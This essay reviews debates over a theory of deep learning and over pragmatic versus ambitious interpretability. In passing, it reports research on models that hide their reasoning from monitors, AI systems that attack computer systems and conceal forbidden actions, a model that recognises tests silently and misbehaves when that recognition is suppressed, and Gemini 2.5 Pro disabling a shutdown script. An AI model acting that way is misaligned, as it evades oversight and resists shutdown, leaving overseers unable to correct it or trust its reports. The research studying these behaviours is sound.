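The most obvious objection is that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, which gave theorists many new phenomena to explain and an easy way to test their explanations. The field has also attracted physicists and neuroscientists, and other major sciences took decades to develop. This makes past failure weaker evidence against finding a theory, but supporters could keep giving the same reply even if the programme never succeeded.

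Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade. This list is a better answer because critics can check whether the problems get solved. One problem is to calculate how fast the loss falls as models get larger. Engineers currently measure this by training a series of models, and Simon and colleagues say no theory can reliably predict it in realistic settings.

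Another objection is that large language models are too complex to understand from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that reaching such an understanding will take a long time, but expect "local theories" of small parts of deep learning to be useful before then. The learning-rate result supports this view. But a local theory of representations can leave out what people most want to know. Co-occurrence statistics explain why models represent the months in a circle, but not why Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition.

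Some critics think theorists work at the wrong level, because a model's behaviour is what matters. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers need to study models at the levels of physics, biology and psychology, where psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Interpretability, as the biology, would connect the other two. This division of labour is sensible but leaves a problem for safety. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour more than guarantees about the worst case, while many safety questions concern one rare behaviour. A formula could predict a model's average loss very well without helping anyone predict that behaviour.

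Others argue that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, while Simon and colleagues say it needs both. The work on word embeddings strongly supports the critics, since the interesting shapes came from the statistics of the text. But the number of dimensions mattered too, and in the toy models of superposition the choice of loss and weight decay changed how a network represented the same data. So the field does need both theories, although Simon and colleagues count a theory of natural data among their unsolved problems.

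### The case for studying large models now

People already use large models, and developers need to know what these models are doing long before a theory can explain it. One common safety check is to read a model's answers and its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team expects this check to become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

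Natural language autoencoders are one tool for such investigations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. No derivation from a training loss can currently provide comparable findings for a model of this size.

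Simon and colleagues themselves give another argument for empirical work, which is that meaning is hard to express in formulas. Nobody can write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. The word2vec theory has a mild form of this problem. It gives a formula for the second principal component, but someone still has to look at the nearest words to see that they concern government.

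Experimenters have also made many of the discoveries that theorists later explained. Besides the Fourier features in modular addition, they found induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Simon and colleagues welcome this, and note that discoveries in neighbouring fields have often driven physics in the same way. Sometimes the theory came first, as when Shai and colleagues predicted the fractal of beliefs before they looked for it in a transformer. Theorists have benefited from having something to explain, but that doesn't settle how researchers should divide their time today.

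Some findings about mechanisms have led to better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to sceptics published at Stanford University, gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image networks to find a classifier that beat the previous best. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These improvements made networks more capable, so they are only indirect evidence that interpretability can make networks safer.

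### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Empirical researchers also disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability try to explain the whole network, while those who pursue pragmatic interpretability try to learn enough to solve a particular problem.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from the first goal to the second. The announcement attracted attention partly because Neel Nanda had reverse-engineered the modular addition transformer. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

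The DeepMind team now wants every project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that shows progress towards a real safety goal. This is partly a reaction to its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. The team had judged them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features, but later decided that this revealed little about what they were useful for. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. The autoencoders were useful, however, for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

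Its main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

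Sometimes the team doesn't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied.

The DeepMind team doubts that toy models and tiny language models are good places to look for insights, which counts against much of the analytical work. It thinks researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over to large models, and it holds such projects to a higher standard. Yet derivations meet one of its main demands unusually well. The team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if understanding the phenomenon would help with a safety goal. The formulas for word2vec and modular addition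 make many falsifiable predictions, but theorists would find it hard to demonstrate their connection to safety.

One commenter on the announcement objected that planning research around its expected impact discourages major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an idea is working. Such an early check may suit experiments on existing models, but few of the derivations described earlier would have produced much in that time.

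*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if researchers must beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands why. The post uses natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. This is a reasonable worry about relying on them as monitors, but it is less of a problem when investigators use them to suggest ideas and then test those ideas another way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

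*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original goal of fully understanding a network. It compares this to using a debugger, which shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once, while printing a few values gives one clue at a time. It also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, so developers need to know why a safety method works to know when it will fail.

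The post's evidence of progress is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the MLPs. OpenAI's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models with simpler circuits, so the result doesn't show that existing models are equally easy to explain. The post also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of.

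A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. Compact proofs have the same difficulty, since they must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. The commenter added that if the ambitious camp settles for good approximate arguments, its goal is no longer so different from the pragmatic one. Another commenter thought a difference remained, because training a model against a warning signal encourages problems that the signal doesn't detect. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

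Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, has given the ambitious camp new hope. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, have one main function, counting each neuron's two directions of activation separately. If that estimate is right, researchers could study neurons directly instead of training sparse autoencoders.

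Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image network. Improvements to its architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network represented broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, for example, instead of combining unrelated concepts. If so, the toy models of superposition would be a poor guide to such neurons, but superposition could still occur in a language model's residual stream, where tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions.

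Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. Goodfire has some evidence that weak activations matter little. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. But it also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

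Anthropic's team has meanwhile become more pragmatic. It used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but more of that research now describes models at other levels of abstraction.

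### Understanding mechanisms through their history

Meeting some of these practical needs requires studying training. Anthropic wants to anticipate how its training will affect future models, and Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Reverse-engineering a trained model can show what went wrong in that model, but predicting how the next one will behave requires some account of how training produces behaviour.

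Naomi Saphra argued in 2022 for studying mechanisms by looking at how they develop during training. Simon and colleagues make the same argument by citing the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Cammarata's essay happens to contain an example, a neuron that responds both to the letters "iy" and to the phrase "do it yourself". During training, it responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to the phrase that "diy" stands for, which explains a combination that would otherwise look arbitrary.

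Developmental interpretability is a research programme based on this idea. Its researchers study how structure forms during training, and they expect it to form in a sequence of abrupt changes. They use the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which relates such changes to the geometry of the loss landscape. Simon and colleagues see this group as sharing their goal but using different tools. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside pragmatic and ambitious interpretability.

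In the modular addition transformer, the loss on unseen questions gave almost no sign of the method developing inside the network, which shows what the approach can add. But singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and researchers have to show separately that its conclusions hold for gradient descent. The approach also requires copies of the model saved during training, which companies rarely publish. An engineer who has to stop a model from misbehaving today may not need to know how the behaviour arose.

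A theory of how circuits form also needs a definition of a circuit. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, much as organisms do in evolution, and concludes that this idea leads to very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit. Simon and colleagues likewise list a formal definition of features, circuits and mechanisms among their open problems. Until researchers agree on a definition, theorists can derive specific patterns in the weights, such as sine waves, but not the formation of "circuits" in general.

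### Has AI made derivations cheaper?

Simon and colleagues also discuss the objection that AI will understand neural networks before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, and that AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, so they expect human experts to remain involved. They made this prediction in April 2026. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which makes the prediction less convincing.

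Making proofs easier to produce would help most where theorists already know what they want to prove. For example, Im and colleagues could try to extend their guarantee beyond the first few steps of training, and Cowsik and colleagues could try to prove the symmetry they assumed.

Choosing what to prove is often harder than proving it, because it depends on finding the right simplification. AI agents could do this too, by trying many simplifications and training networks to test each one. Derivations suit this automation because a proof checker can verify the mathematics and a training run can test the prediction.

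AI also reduces the human work needed for reverse engineering. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits on a large scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. So the reduction in work doesn't clearly favour either approach. Results are harder to check in reverse engineering, though, because nothing like a proof checker exists for claims such as that a feature represents "harmful request".

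Finally, Simon and colleagues reply that people will need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems. This holds even if AI does all the mathematics, but it means a correct proof is not enough. The formula for the two-input autoencoder was helpful because people could see where its coefficient came from. A proof too long for people to follow might establish which representation a network will learn without showing them why.
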